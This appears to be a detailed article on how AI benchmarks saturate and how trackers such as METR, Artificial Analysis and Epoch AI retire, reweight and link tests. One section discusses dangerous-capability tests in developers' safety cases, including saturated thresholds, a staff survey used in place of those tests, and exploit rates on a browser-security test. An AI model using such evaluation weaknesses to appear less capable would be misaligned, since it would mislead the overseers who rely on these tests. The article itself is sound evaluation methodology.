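The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that scores bunch up near the maximum when an ordinary exam saturates, whereas METR's intervals become very wide when its suite does. METR fits a curve to each model's results that falls from near 100% success on short tasks towards 0% on long ones. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. To locate that point, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually passes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the suite already had too few tasks that the model usually fails. The model's curve implies that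 it would succeed about 37% of the time even on a 30-hour task, and the suite has no longer tasks.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 5 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h |

The estimate for Opus 4.5 dates from before METR enlarged the suite in January 2026. All three intervals extend further above the estimate than below it, both in hours and in proportion. Mythos Preview has a higher estimate than Opus 4.6, but the upper end of its interval is lower, so the upper ends are a poor guide to how the models compare.

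METR's "at least 16 hours" is also weaker than the "at least 4" in the example above. The interval begins at 8.5 hours, so the true horizon could be well below 16. A censored regression that treated 16 hours as a certain minimum would understate the uncertainty and could make progress look too fast. To include Mythos Preview in a trend, a tracker should fit the passes and failures on individual tasks, or at least use the whole interval.

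#### How much the estimate depends on the analysis

METR published a detailed study of these problems in March 2026, when Opus 4.6 was the top model it had measured. It had just corrected a fitting mistake that made the curves too shallow and so inflated the 50% horizons of recent models. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20%. METR then tried other reasonable choices, which greatly changed its estimate for Opus 4.6.

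| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 h |
| Cap all task lengths at 8 hours | about 10 to 11 h |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as passed | 9 h |
| Use the same steepness for every model's curve | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjust for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out the public tasks | 7 h 11 min |

Surprisingly, giving Opus 4.6 credit for more successes on short tasks lowers its horizon by a quarter. The model occasionally failed very easy tasks, and METR's curve has to fall slowly to fit those failures, which moves the 50% point toward longer tasks. Without them, the curve can fall more steeply and crosses 50% earlier. Because there are so few long tasks to constrain the curve, tasks that take people a few minutes can change an estimate of what a model can do in a day.

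The 8-hour cap applies to the tasks rather than to the models' results. Errors in task lengths are large, and the longest recorded times are more likely to be too high than too low, so METR tested what would happen if no task really took more than eight hours. Some models still had a horizon above eight hours, which METR takes as evidence that a few badly overestimated tasks don't explain the long horizons. The fitted curve can therefore return a value longer than any task in the data, so the tracker's maintainers have to decide where measurement ends and extrapolation begins.

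All the results in the table lie within the published interval for Opus 4.6, but they aren't equally credible. When METR left out groups of related tasks, curves with a shared steepness best predicted the model's results on them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* later found that this method beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. The better-supported method gives Opus 4.6 a horizon about 30% below the published one. Across recent models, alternative curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%. A 35% reduction would lower Mythos Preview's horizon from 16 hours to 10.4, which is also within its interval.

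#### Whether higher reliability leaves more room

After METR published the result for Mythos Preview, the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the graph. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, called this a red herring. He argued that Mythos Preview had reached the end of the suite only at a 50% success rate, and that METR could have kept using the same tasks by requiring 80% or 95%.

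METR's formula shows how much room that would leave. If *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve, the horizon at success rate *p* is:

*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, this implies a β of 1, a 95% horizon of about 51 minutes, and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. Marcus is right that these values are far below the suite's limit.

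However, the headroom at 80% would last only a little over a year at METR's long-run pace of one doubling every six to seven months, since going from 4 hours to 16 takes two doublings. The 80% horizon is also sensitive to the choice of curve, and alternative fits raised it by up to 100% for recent models. Because METR's curve has only two parameters, results on long tasks can also affect the 80% horizon. If a model improves on tasks it passes only 20% of the time, the extra successes make the curve shallower and may lower the model's 80% horizon.

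Faulty tasks make horizons harder to measure at higher levels of reliability. METR estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, no model could exceed 98%, and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero. Marcus's proposal thus avoids the shortage of long tasks but requires many more short ones with almost no errors. It does measure something that matters to users, because a model that fails half the time is of little use when nobody checks its work.

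#### The longer tasks of November 2026

Mythos Preview was the last model on METR's original chart. By August, METR's page listed three newer models, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, without horizon estimates. METR publishes only estimates it is confident in, and it attributes gaps in coverage to limited capacity. It doesn't link these three omissions to the 16-hour limit, but a reader who took the chart as complete would have seen no progress after May.

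*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's new evaluations of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new version of METR's time horizon chart adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as tasks that are more open-ended. One of these requires models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, so that task is still far from saturated.

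Adding longer tasks raises the limit, but it is hard to establish how long they take people. Lee calculates that, since METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to make time for it. The alternative is to ask experts for an estimate, as METR had already done for 29% of the tasks in the previous suite. According to METR, about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of three for a single timed attempt. A task estimated at 160 hours could therefore take 40 hours or 640. Errors in different tasks partly cancel out, but if experts consistently overestimate long tasks, every horizon in that range will be too high.

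## Deciding when to retire a benchmark, and how much of it

METR could extend its range by adding longer tasks, but many benchmarks are fixed sets of questions. When one stops being useful, a tracker can retire all or part of it by removing it from an index or from active reporting. Saturation is the most familiar reason to do this, but there are at least four others, and each calls for different evidence.

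### Five grounds for retirement

| Ground | Evidence a tracker needs | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The leading models tie when compared question by question, and their scores are near an audited ceiling | Stricter scoring, or dropping only the questions that every leading model passes |
| Stale data | Few of the current leading models have results | Running those models |
| Contamination | Models can reproduce answers, or they score lower on fresh versions of the questions | New or private questions |
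| Faulty grading | An audit finds correct work marked wrong, or bad work marked right | Repairing the test and regrading |
| Loss of relevance | The tasks no longer resemble the work that the index should represent | A lower weight in the index |

The reason for retiring a benchmark also determines what happens to its old scores. Saturation and loss of relevance don't invalidate them, so a tracker can keep the chart and stop updating it. Contamination and faulty grading cast doubt on past results too. If models had seen the answers, some of their earlier gains may not be real, and the tracker has to mark or recalculate that part of the trend.

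When a benchmark's grading is wrong, fixing it is often better than retiring the benchmark. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis raised the time limit for running programs on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, from 60 to 300 seconds. Some correct programs had failed because they ran too slowly for the old limit, so the firm also regraded the models. In the same update, it corrected 16 answer keys in AA-LCR, its 100-question test of reasoning over long documents. A model that answered every question correctly could have lost up to 16 points because of those errors.

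Stricter scoring can sometimes make a test that looks saturated useful again. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Anthropic counts a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds. By this measure, a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt at each challenge will solve about 96% of them, and a model with a 20% chance will solve 99.9%. The second model is twice as reliable, but its score is only four points higher. Reporting the average success rate per attempt would show this difference without any new runs.

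Of the reasons to retire a benchmark, loss of relevance is the hardest to support with evidence. When Artificial Analysis changed its index in September 2026, it described the new tasks as closer to real-world use but gave no measure of how close they were. A tracker can make judgements about relevance easier to check by stating in advance what kind of work its index should represent.

### Written rules and case-by-case decisions

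A tracker that decides case by case can take more into account, but readers can't tell whether it would have made the same decision with a different model in the lead. A written rule removes that doubt if the tracker publishes it before the results come in.

The blogger datamager published a rule for retiring tests in August 2026, after rebuilding the Artificial Analysis index on a scale with no upper limit. The rule is to replace any test on which the top models will probably score above 90% within six months. It also requires at least three tests rated above the best model's ability and limits each test to 40% of the measurement. At the time, only two tests were that difficult. To apply the rule, datamager forecast when each test would saturate.

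| Test | Forecast saturation | Removed or replaced by Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Already saturated | September 2026 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | About October 2026 | September 2026 |
| AA-LCR | Early 2027 | October 2026 |
| CritPt | Early 2027 | October 2026 |
| τ³-Banking | After 2028 | September 2026 |
| SciCode | After 2028 | October 2026 |

Within about three months, none of the six tests remained in the index in its existing form. Artificial Analysis may have removed the last two before they saturated, so their removal doesn't prove those forecasts wrong. But we can't use a rule that covers only saturation to predict removals made for other reasons.

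CodeSOTA's *Saturated & Legacy Benchmarks* uses a simpler rule, which flags a benchmark after two or more years without a significant improvement in the best score. This is too slow for benchmarks like ARC-AGI-2, which became saturated within about 18 months. If its best score stopped rising now, the flag would not appear until late 2028.

Other trackers rely more on judgement. Artificial Analysis publishes a dated list of changes to its index and gives reasons for many of them, but it sets no threshold for removal. The 2023 Stanford AI Index omitted benchmarks because of "minimal progress", without defining the term. Epoch AI's exact cut-offs determine which models enter its index, not which benchmarks leave it. METR's 16-hour limit is exact, but METR announced it the same day it published a result at the limit.

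Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers set out, when they create a benchmark, how they will revise, expand or retire it. The plan needs room for exceptions, because the leading models may also tie on a benchmark that has stagnated but later recovers, as ARC-AGI-3 did. As a compromise, the written rule could trigger a review, after which the tracker publishes its decision and reasons.

### When new results dry up

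Many leaderboards depend on submissions, and developers have little to gain from submitting a new model to a test that older models have mastered. Developers also drop such tests from their own testing reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 leaves out biology tests that had saturated with Opus 4.5.

For example, the best overall scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE levelled off at 91.2 and 91.3, according to CodeSOTA, and the last update was in October 2022. The developers of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini don't submit their models. If a tracker extended the line at 91.3 to the present, its chart would show four years without progress, when nobody had submitted a leading model. Stale scores can also make a benchmark look saturated. A gap of 0.1 points suggests only that the leading models of 2022 were tied.

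A tracker with missing results can carry the last score forward or drop the benchmark. Suppose an index averages ten benchmarks, and a developer publishes a new model's results on only five of them, each showing a 10-point gain. The table shows what the tracker would report in two situations.

| Why five results are missing | True average gain | Reported gain if old scores are carried forward | Reported gain if the five are dropped |
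|---|---|---|---|
| The developer ran them, found no gain and left them out | 5 points | 5 points | 10 points |
| Nobody ran them, but the model would have gained 10 points on each | 10 points | 5 points | 10 points |

Carrying old scores forward creates a false plateau if the model would have improved on the missing tests. Dropping the tests exaggerates progress if developers publish only their gains, and Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the available results may be selectively reported. The published data are the same in both situations, so a tracker has to run new models on the old tests to find out which method is right. If a full run is too expensive, a random sample of the tasks will show whether scores have changed much.

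The AI Index's omissions in 2023 raise a similar problem. According to Stanford HAI, the report included just over 20 of the 50 or so benchmarks. The team left some out for lack of progress, so it selected benchmarks partly by the progress it was trying to chart. Suppose the 20 published benchmarks had gained 5 points on average and the other 30 had gained half a point. The published average would be more than twice the true average of 2.3 points. The AI Index could have avoided this by listing the omitted benchmarks and their scores in an appendix.

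Akhtar and colleagues excluded BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of language tasks, because its leaderboard was not sufficiently up to date. This kept them from treating old scores as current, although they don't say how old is too old. Their estimate of how many benchmarks are saturated therefore applies only to tests with fairly recent results. They later mention BIG-Bench's breadth as a feature that helps benchmarks resist saturation, but they can't check whether BIG-Bench has resisted it without recent scores.

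CodeSOTA's two-year limit doesn't solve this problem, because it counts the time since the last improvement rather than since the last result. Of the 17 benchmarks on the site's saturated list, six are marked as abandoned or no longer used by researchers. The lack of new records on those six doesn't show how well today's models would do on them.

Counting how many current models have results would be a better test of whether a benchmark is stale than a time limit. For example, a tracker could call a benchmark stale when fewer than three of the five leading models have scores on the same setup. This rule works at any pace of progress, and it shows which runs are missing.

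### What Artificial Analysis removed, and why

Artificial Analysis has revised its index often enough to provide a detailed record of retirement decisions. The table combines its version history with the reasons given in its announcements, except for version 4.0, where the reason comes from VentureBeat. It reported that the older tests had become too easy for leading models.

| Version | Removed or replaced | Stated reason |
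|---|---|---|
| 2.1, August 2025 | MATH-500, AIME 2024 | None in the version history |
| 4.0, January 2026 | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | Saturation |
| 4.1, June 2026 | IFBench | Saturation |
| 4.1, June 2026 | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | Newer versions are harder, more realistic and better at separating leading models |
| 4.2, September 2026 | GPQA Diamond | Saturation |
| 4.3, September 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | More realism, more private tests and less saturation |
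| 5.0, October 2026 | Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt | Revised versions replaced them |
| 5.0, October 2026 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR | None in the announcement |
| 5.0.1, November 2026 | Nothing | The firm only regraded CritPt v2 |

These are 16 removals or replacements in about 15 months. Artificial Analysis or VentureBeat attributed five to saturation alone. In six cases, a new version or a similar test replaced the old one, and the other five have no stated reason. None of the ten tests in version 4.0 remained in its original form in version 5.0, ten months later.

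Scores from other sources support some of these decisions. In results Anthropic published in February 2026, five leading models scored between 98.0% and 99.3% on τ²-Bench Telecom, a simulation of technical support. The benchmark has 114 tasks, so the best and worst of the five were one or two tasks apart. Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark four months later.

The firm kept GPQA Diamond in the index even longer, until September, although Epoch AI had called it clearly saturated in May. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that it had held back updates to keep the index stable while developers were releasing major models. The delay probably did little harm. GPQA had a weight of 6%, and one model had already scored 93.2% in February, so a perfect score would have added only about 0.4 points to that model's index value. A saturated test with a large weight needs attention more urgently.

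Artificial Analysis reduced the weight of two tests before removing them. τ³-Banking, which simulates customer service at a bank, had a weight of 14% in June and 5% in early September, and was removed by the end of that month. GDPval-AA, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations, went from 20% to 10% and then to zero. The firm doesn't describe this as a policy, but lowering a weight in stages divides one large change in the index into smaller ones.

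Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the removal of GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR without giving a reason. All three used public data, and the same update raised the share of the index that uses private questions or answers from 45% to 60%, so worry about contamination or gaming is a plausible explanation. But the firm had also just repaired SciCode and AA-LCR, so readers may wonder whether it found further faults. The reason matters because SciCode's old scores are still valid if the benchmark was saturated, but may not be if its grading was still faulty.

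### Retiring only some of the questions

CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics problems, is the clearest example of partial retirement. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 11.5%. By October, the benchmark's creators had revised the problems and Artificial Analysis had started letting models run code, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. Seven leading models solved 30 of the revised problems in all five attempts. Artificial Analysis removed those 30 from its index and kept the other 40.

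GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the remaining problems and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both models solve the other 30, their scores on the full set would be about 84% and 78%. The gap is 11 points on the subset and 6.3 on the full set, but in both cases it amounts to 4.4 problems. Removing problems that both models solve doesn't strengthen the evidence that the models differ, but it does increase the gap's effect on the index. CritPt has a weight of 10%, so GPT-6 Astra's advantage adds 1.1 index points instead of 0.6.

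#### How past results bias later comparisons

Choosing questions based on models' results can favour models whose results weren't used in the selection. Suppose model A is one of the seven used. It solves all 30 easy problems and 20 of the 40 hard ones, for 71% of the full set. Model B, released later, solves 25 of the easy problems and 22 of the hard ones, for 67%. On the hard subset alone, B leads by 55% to 50%, because the five easy problems that it failed and A solved have been removed.

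The bias is stronger when designers keep only questions that particular models fail. Two equally good models might each answer 300 of 1,000 questions correctly, with no connection between which ones they get right. If the designers keep only the 700 questions that the first model fails, it will score 0% on them and the second will score about 30%. Humanity's Last Exam selected questions partly by testing them on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Artificial Analysis therefore discourages comparing those six with models that played no part in the selection.

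CritPt's rule is gentler because it dropped a problem only if all seven models solved it in all 35 attempts. Luck still affects which problems are dropped. If the models each solve a problem 98% of the time, the chance that all 35 attempts succeed is 0.98^35, or about 49%, so one of two equally difficult problems can be dropped while the other is kept. Scoring the seven models on the runs used for selection would also put them at a slight disadvantage, because some problems stayed in only because of an unlucky failure. Fresh runs remove this disadvantage.

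Repeated pruning can also hide progress. If, after every major release, a tracker removed the questions that all leading models pass, the best score might stay near 70% for years while the models solved harder and harder problems. Artificial Analysis avoids this between versions by keeping the same 40 problems. It still runs all 70 and publishes the full score separately, so readers can see how the selection affects the score.

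Another way to avoid these biases is to select questions without using model results. For one of its safety tests, Anthropic used the 45 valid tasks in SWE-bench Verified that humans estimated would take an engineer more than an hour. Such estimates can be wrong, but they don't favour one model over another.

Partial retirement can also address several problems at once. Artificial Analysis cut AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It removed saturated questions, corrected ambiguous or wrong ones, and added new ones. It also removed the 600 questions it had published, a precaution that didn't require proof of contamination. Models score about two points lower on average on the new version's overall measure, which combines accuracy with a penalty for wrong answers. The firm warns against comparing scores from the two versions directly.

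### Keeping a retired test running

Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, because it no longer distinguished leading models well enough. But the firm still runs it on new models and publishes the results, as it does with GPQA Diamond and τ³-Banking. By contrast, it has retired MATH-500, AIME 2025, MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench from active reporting.

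A test that is saturated for leading models can still be useful for weaker ones. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks that joined the index in version 5.0, most of the models with downloadable weights that Artificial Analysis tested scored under 10%. It is hard to tell from such low scores which of these models is better, and an older, easier test may separate them well. Continuing to run the older test can also reveal that a new model has become worse at something its predecessors had mastered. It also keeps the data current and provides the overlapping results that a tracker needs to link the old test to a new one.

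The cost of continuing to run a benchmark depends on how many runs it needs and how long each one is. Artificial Analysis runs each of IFBench's 294 questions five times, which produces 1,470 short answers per model. τ³-Banking requires only 485 runs, but each can take up to 200 steps. A tracker that can't afford to keep running an expensive test on every model could run it on one leading model from each developer, or use a fixed random sample of the tasks.

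### Tests that show a model lacks a dangerous capability

Developers also use benchmarks in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release. A low score can rule out a dangerous capability if any model with that capability would pass the test. Once a model passes, the test can't show whether it has the capability, since the test may be much easier than the real activity.

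Anthropic reached this point with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its safety policy requires additional safeguards for any model that can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic had built research and programming tests to show that its models were not yet that capable.

| Test | Threshold | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level machine-learning code | 100 times faster | 190 times, or 427 times with experimental software |
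| Speeding up language-model training | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| Scaled-down research projects | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language, complex cases | 90% | 66% |

Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests in this area were saturated, and that it would probably discontinue them. The first two tests are saturated only in the sense that models have passed the threshold below which a score was reassuring. They measure speed-up, which has no fixed maximum, so they could still show which of two models is better. Anthropic also described all its cybersecurity tests as saturated, although Opus 4.6 scored 66% on one of them, CyberGym. A tracker should not retire a benchmark from a trend just because a developer has retired it from a safety case, or the other way round.

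Faulty tasks are especially harmful in this kind of test because they can make a model look safer than it is. On the 45 long tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which Anthropic used for a lower threshold, Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24, just short of the 50% mark. If ten of the tasks had rejected correct work and the model had passed none of those ten, it would have solved 61% of the sound tasks, putting it above the mark.

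#### What replaced the saturated tests

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff. It asked 16 researchers and engineers whether three months of improvements to the surrounding software would probably make Opus 4.6 a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who gave the more worrying answers. It reports that they either had a different or easier threshold in mind or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

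The evaluator METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's conclusion about risk rested primarily on this survey. The 16 people surveyed are a small sample, and they work for the company whose model they were judging. The follow-up was also one-sided, because Anthropic describes no similar conversations with the 11 who had given reassuring answers, some of whom might also have changed their minds. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model but argued in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic's process was breaking down.

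A developer can also keep a test in use by moving its threshold. In one of Anthropic's biology trials, experts write a laboratory protocol with a model's help, and graders count the critical failures out of 18. Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign, and the experts who used Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, not far above it. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the threshold to 1.8 after consulting experts, and a new group using that model averaged 6.6. Anthropic considers the new threshold more representative of the obstacles people would face in practice. That may be right, but lowering the threshold makes the same score more reassuring, so the decision should rest on evidence other than the scores.

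Later system cards rely on comparisons with earlier models. In May 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4.8 remained low, partly because the model did not advance beyond Claude Mythos Preview. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described it as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk.

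This argument still depends on tests that separate the models. If both models pass every test, the new one could still be more capable. By May, harder cybersecurity tests were separating models again. R&D World reports that with safeguards off, Mythos Preview produced a full working exploit for 70.8% of the targets in a Firefox browser test, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. But comparison can't provide reassurance about a model more capable than all its predecessors, which is when a safety case matters most.

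Laws and policies that name particular benchmarks face the same problem, because officials often can't revise the rules as fast as the benchmarks go out of date. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), the group behind Akhtar and colleagues' study, warns that the worst case is saturation on a flawed benchmark, because it creates false confidence that a question about capabilities is settled. A policy could name the capability instead of a benchmark, and require a test that some current models still fail.

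Saturated safety tests remain useful for weaker models, such as small ones that anyone can download, because a failing score can still rule out a capability. A developer that stops using a saturated test on its strongest models should state which question it can no longer answer.

### A retirement checklist

1. Write down the ground for retirement before calculating how it would change the index.
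2. Count how many of the five leading models have recent results on the same setup. If there are fewer than three, run the missing models, or end the line on the chart at the last real result.
3. For saturation, compare the leading models question by question and measure their distance from an audited ceiling. Then check whether a stricter score, such as success on every attempt, would still separate them.
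4. For contamination or faulty grading, decide which past scores are also affected, and correct or mark them.
5. Decide whether to remove the whole test, remove some questions or lower its weight. If you remove questions, publish the selection rule, name the models you used, score those models on fresh runs and keep the list fixed until the next version.
6. Find out whether anyone uses the test in a safety case or a regulation. If so, tell them before you stop running it, and keep it going until they have a replacement or have acknowledged the gap.
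7. Calculate the old and new versions of the index for the same models, and publish both.
8. Record the date, the reason, the evidence and the last full set of scores. State whether you will still run the test on new models.
9. Set a date to review the decision, and say what result would bring the benchmark back.

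## Linking retired benchmarks to their replacements

When a tracker replaces a saturated benchmark with a harder one, scores fall. The same top model may score 95% on the old benchmark and 40% on the new one. To continue its trend line, the tracker has to estimate how much harder the new benchmark is, which is possible only with scores from models tested on both. If older models were tested only on the old benchmark and newer models only on the new one, a low score on the new benchmark could mean either that the questions are hard or that the model is weak.

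School exams such as the SAT, an American university entrance exam, repeat a few questions of known difficulty to keep scores from different years comparable. The blogger datamager argues that AI trackers should instead link benchmarks through models tested on both, because benchmark questions leak into training data but a released model never changes. Trackers have to test those models before they become unavailable. Artificial Analysis, for example, had to replace two Google models it used as graders when they were deprecated. Models with downloadable weights are safer links, because a tracker can keep a copy and run it on any future test.

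### Splicing two tests on shared models

The simplest link is a splice, which adds a constant to every score on the new test. Suppose three models took both tests:

| Model | Old test | New test | Difference in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 2.60 |
| B | 70% | 15% | 2.58 |
| C | 80% | 23% | 2.59 |

The models average 70% on the old test and 16% on the new one, so if the tracker used plain accuracy, it would add 54 points to each new score. A later model that scores 60% on the new test would then get an impossible 114%. Using log odds avoids this problem. The tracker adds 2.6 units to the new score's log odds, which makes the later model's 60% equivalent to about 95% on the old test.

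The splice fails if the tracker waits until all the models scored on both tests are near the old test's ceiling. Suppose three such models fail 8, 8 and 7 of the old test's 500 questions, and score 30%, 40% and 50% on the new test. The standard error of each old score is then about 0.37 log-odds units, compared with 0.10 for a model scoring 70% on the old test.

Faulty answer keys can do even more damage. If 1% of the keys are wrong, a model that scores 98.5% may have answered 99.5% of the correctly keyed questions right, which makes its log odds 1.1 units too low, as large as the gap between 50% and 75%. The same faults lower the log odds of a model at 70% by only 0.03 units. The splice carries the 1.1-unit error over to every model after the join, so the tracker reports less progress than there was.

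The tracker also needs to convert units on one test into units on the other, because some tests separate models more sharply. In this example, the weakest and strongest models are 0.85 units apart on the new test and 0.14 apart on the old one. Matching these gaps would mean dividing all progress on the new test by six, but the 0.14 comes from a difference of one question. If the strongest model had failed 9 old questions instead of 7, the same calculation would turn every later improvement into a decline.

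The shared models most useful for linking two tests score between about 20% and 80% on both. If the new test is too hard for any model to do this, the tracker needs a third test of intermediate difficulty. For example, if the gap between the tests is 6 log-odds units, a model that scores 50% on the old test will score about 0.25% on the new one. With a bridging test halfway between them, one group of models can link the old test to the bridge and a stronger group can link the bridge to the new test. Both links add error, and if their errors are independent and equally large, the combined error is 1.4 times as large as either one.

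### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index makes many such links at once. It is based on item response theory, a method from educational testing that places test-takers and questions on one scale. Epoch AI applies it to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point, and it tends to be shallow if the benchmark's tasks vary widely in difficulty.

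In log odds, the formula becomes slope × (capability − difficulty). If two tests have the same slope, the difference between a model's log odds on the two tests is the same for every model, and this difference is the constant in the simple splice. If the slopes differ, no single constant works.

Epoch AI illustrates this with ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. The last two columns below show how precisely one result estimates a model's capability if scores vary by 10 percentage points in the middle of the scale and less towards the ends, as in Epoch AI's formula.

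| Capability | Expected ARC-AGI score | Expected WeirdML score | Error from ARC-AGI result (index points) | Error from WeirdML result (index points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145.4 | 50% | 50% | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| 160 | 95.5% | 76% | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| 165 | 98.4% | 83% | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| 175 | 99.8% | 91% | 21 | 8.9 |

ARC-AGI has saturated for models at 160 and 165, whose expected scores are close to the ceiling and less than three points apart. WeirdML has not saturated for these models, and their expected scores on it are more than six points apart. For models around 145, however, ARC-AGI is a much better test. The formula estimates that the two benchmarks are equally precise at about 163, but it assumes that noise almost disappears near 100%. If ARC-AGI has faulty tasks, they are equally precise at a lower level.

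The slope also determines how long a test stays useful. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that is about 11 months for ARC-AGI and two and a half years for WeirdML.

#### How the three quantities are fitted

Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, using only the benchmark scores. These estimates depend on one another, since a given score suggests a more capable model if the benchmark was hard, and a benchmark looks harder if capable models did badly on it. Epoch AI therefore chooses the combination of estimates that best fits all the scores at once. This works because most models have scores on several benchmarks and most benchmarks have scores from many models.

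Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged, as does doubling every distance between them and halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two values are set by definition, so they have no margin of error, and every other model's margin of error applies to its position relative to them.

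The two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, always stay 20 points apart on the published scale, so a change in the estimated distance between them rescales all the other gaps. If new results increase that distance by 10% before conversion to index points, the other gaps shrink by 9%, and growth of 14 points a year becomes 12.7.

The index now uses a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each quantity. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The published value is the average of the range, with an interval that contains 90% of it. The model also estimates from the data how much slopes usually vary between benchmarks, so a benchmark with few results gets a slope closer to the typical one.

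### Why saturated tests stay in the fit

A saturated test slows the rise of an index that averages scores, but it does little harm in a fitted scale like Epoch AI's. For a model at 175 on that scale, an ARC-AGI result has an error of 21 points, so it carries little weight next to results from harder tests. ARC-AGI still measures a model at 145 to within two points, so removing it would make the older part of the trend less certain.

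Old tests also help trackers compare models from distant generations. Ho and colleagues note that very early language models would all score 0% on FrontierMath, while recent reasoning models would be nearly perfect on WinoGrande, an old commonsense test. A tracker can't compare the two generations using either benchmark alone, but it can link them through a chain of intermediate models and tests. If it deletes the easiest tests, early models may have too few results left to stay in the index.

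Epoch AI has added older benchmarks to its index, taking the scores from developers' own reports. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now combines 41 benchmarks. A tracker doesn't have to run every new model on all of them, as long as it keeps the old results and has enough overlap between neighbouring generations.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a similar scale from 4,605 benchmark scores and estimated that AI prices, adjusted for model quality, fall by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. When Zhu excluded the benchmarks flagged for contamination, the ranking of models hardly changed, with an agreement of 0.998 where 1 is perfect. But the distances between models did change, and the price trend moved by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the original estimate. A stable ranking is therefore not enough to show that a tracker's trend is sound.

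### The paper behind the index

Ho and colleagues, a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, published the method in December 2025. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with three or fewer results. They used these scores to estimate 255 unknowns: a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark.

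The original version chose the values that minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. It used the WinoGrande benchmark as its anchor, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The error bars showed how far an estimate could move before the fit became 5% worse. This range measures sensitivity but has no probability attached, which helps explain why Epoch AI later changed the method.

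On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The leading models gained 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. With the paper's estimates for the models that anchor today's index, this converts to 13 or 16 index points a year, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is used.

To check the scale, the researchers compared predicted and actual scores. The model explained an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81% on those with more than 40. This is a fairly weak check, because the model had been fitted to the same scores.

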